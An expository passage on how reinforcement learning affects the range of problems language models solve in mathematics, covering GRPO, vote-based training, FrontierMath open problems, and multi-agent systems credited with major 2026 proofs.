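Zhou attributes any loss of coverage to problems that the base model solves only rarely. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, here eight attempts at the same problem. If all eight fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 43% of the time if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.1, 92% if p is 0.01, and 98% if p is 0.002. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied, so a rare correct approach can disappear before training rewards it.

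To test this explanation, Zhou removed the rewards for problems that the base model had failed to solve in eight trial attempts. On those problems, training only penalised the model for moving away from the base model's answers. On Omni-MATH, accuracy with one attempt rose to 29.0% and coverage with 256 attempts rose to 73.0%, both higher than with the base model or ordinary training. This is fairly good evidence that training doesn't have to reduce coverage.

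The evidence for where the losses occur is weaker. Zhou reports that ordinary training lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems in a separate test of 3,000, but also that it lost only 201 problems of all kinds. The two numbers can't both describe the same set of problems.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. ProRL reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made. Zhou's results don't suggest that longer training is enough by itself. In one run, stopping after 300 training steps instead of 1,000 gave the same accuracy with one attempt and slightly higher coverage with 256 attempts (70.2%, against 68.4%). ProRL's wider range of tasks may have mattered more than its longer training, but these experiments can't separate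 the two.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new problem. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from one in a million to one in a hundred. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly fails, and the trained model succeeds 92% of the time. Training either made the problem solvable or made a very rare solution much more common, depending on the definition. A few hundred attempts can't settle which description is right, and the distinction makes no difference to a user with a limited budget.

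If the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts contains a success, so the model can't learn from its own successes on that problem. It can instead become more reliable at the individual steps by practising on easier problems, where it sometimes succeeds. It can also be trained on solutions from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Zhou points out that distillation and search can bring in solutions the model would not have found by itself, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts mostly changes how often it uses the solutions it already has.

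### Training on the model's own votes

Reinforcement learning usually needs an answer key or a checking program. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), another method from 2025, instead treats the model's majority answer as correct and rewards each attempt that matches it.

When the majority is wrong, this trains the model to repeat its mistake. In the earlier example with one common error, the right answer has a probability of 30% and a particular wrong answer has 45%. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 20. Rewarding the answer that passes a sound check would raise the right answer to 90%. Rewarding the majority answer instead raises the wrong answer to 94% and lowers the right answer to about 3%. Finding a right answer with a sound check would then take about 30 attempts, compared with about three before the training.

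If training on votes had no other effect, it would make a single attempt as accurate as a large vote and reduce coverage to the same level. For the small Llama model that Bay and Yearick studied, accuracy with one attempt would rise from 27% to 45% and coverage would fall from 88% to 45%.

TTRL reports that the trained model was more accurate than the original model's vote. This is possible because what the model learns on one problem affects its answers to others. If the most common answer is right on most problems, training may strengthen methods that correct some of the wrong answers. Rewarding a wrong answer can also do less damage when errors are scattered. If the most common answer is wrong but has only 10% of the votes, most of the attempts that get no reward are wrong too. However, right attempts get no reward either, so training on that problem still favours the wrong answer over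 the right one.

### The first solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve when it launched in early 2026. A program can check any proposed solution. According to Epoch AI's launch page, *FrontierMath*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known solutions but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they recognised a problem as open and gave up, and repeating an attempt that ends this way does not help.

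GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first of these problems when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price prompted it. The problem is to construct large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that avoid a certain pattern. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it came from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Brian had guessed that an expert would need one to three months, and he confirmed the model's solution.

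Epoch AI then ran six models on the problem four times each in the same testing system. *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it.

Four failures are weak evidence about any one model, since they rule out only success rates above about 53%. But the three models that solved the problem succeeded in 5 of 12 runs, and the other three in none of 12. If all six had the same success rate, all five successes would fall to those three models less than 2% of the time. The testing system was the same for every model, so the difference probably comes from the models. For the newer models, a few attempts and a program to check them were enough, so the problem no longer needed many samples.

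The program tests the constructions only at chosen sizes. Epoch AI did not check whether the models in its own runs could also prove the general result.

### What an agent system adds

Most of the better-known results of 2026 came from systems in which several agents write, check and revise. An agent here is a copy of a model that can take actions such as running code. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) has the most direct comparisons with the model alone. Liu helped to build three such systems. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another checks it, in a loop. Danus organises its agents like a research group, and they share a growing network of verified facts. Pharos is a redesign of Danus for stronger models.

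| Problem | Model alone | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A question about matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A question about matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
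| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: new proof in 20 hours |

In each case, a system succeeded where a closely related model had failed. But Liu selected these examples, and the notes don't compare the two at equal compute. A fair test would give the model alone the same number of tokens, spent on independent attempts with a check at the end, and would include problems the systems failed to solve. Without such a test, the table shows that these systems can solve problems a model fails alone, but not that the organisation of the agents is the reason.

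*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that attempted a fixed list of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine of them, or 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. An evolutionary algorithm coordinated the system's agents. Such algorithms generally keep the most promising candidates and vary them, so the attempts were not independent samples. The agents could also call on AlphaProof, a separate system for proving theorems in Lean.

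### Swarms of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about covering a network with loops. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the prompt, which told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, and not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved. Instructions to persist could raise p by keeping the model from giving up early, a problem Epoch AI had seen, but OpenAI's prompt combined them with a lot of parallel work. The proof was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried.

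Claude's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, may seem to show that working in more depth achieves more than trying more ideas. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where these zeros lie, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on the predicted line. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas for proving the hypothesis itself, all of which failed. After a staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. This second run raised the bound to 67.2%.

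The second run went deeper, but it also came after 650 failures, used many tools and included messages of encouragement. It did not prove the Riemann hypothesis either, which was the original task, so the two runs don't measure success on the same problem. Nobody ran 60 independent agents for a day and a half for comparison.

The largest run with a published account was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth fluid flow with a smooth external force can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, or 100 times the longest answer that Yang and colleagues allowed in their experiments.

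OpenAI began the run with a broad search, giving some groups of agents versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents found a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts. During the run, it replaced the model with a version that had more training. The agents finished after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean.

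This run used almost everything that might solve a problem beyond the reach of repeated sampling: long stretches of work, feedback from tools, merged results, a better model and a sound way to check answers. It also had human direction. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on an unusual strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI did not repeat the run with any of these removed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The run does show that parallel agents can be useful when they share what they find, which independent samples never do.

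Parallel attempts with a simple choice at the end are still useful. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted solutions to First Proof, a set of ten unpublished lemmas from mathematicians' current research. OpenAI says that for some of the lemmas, people chose the best of a few attempts. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the ten solutions correct.

### What the successes leave out

Published solutions don't show how often the model failed. After OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not said how many. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this gap as one reason for keeping a fixed set of open problems, where failures are counted too.

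Liu reports that OpenAI's internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI published in a later release, in October, as 372 groups of related results. That is about one group for every 11 problems attempted. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's checking system, in which one agent proposes errors and another confirms them, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it checked, though a mistake does not necessarily make a manuscript's main result false.

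The best-known result in that release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had expected such a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof instead relied on hidden connections between old ones. Epoch AI had similarly written in July that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. A solution can therefore be extremely hard to find even when all of its parts are in the literature. Combining partial results should help most with problems of this kind.

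Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in November, working with Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could have picked this proof out of a set of candidates by reading them, so a mechanical check was needed to know it was right. But the Lean code doesn't show how many approaches failed or how the successful one emerged.
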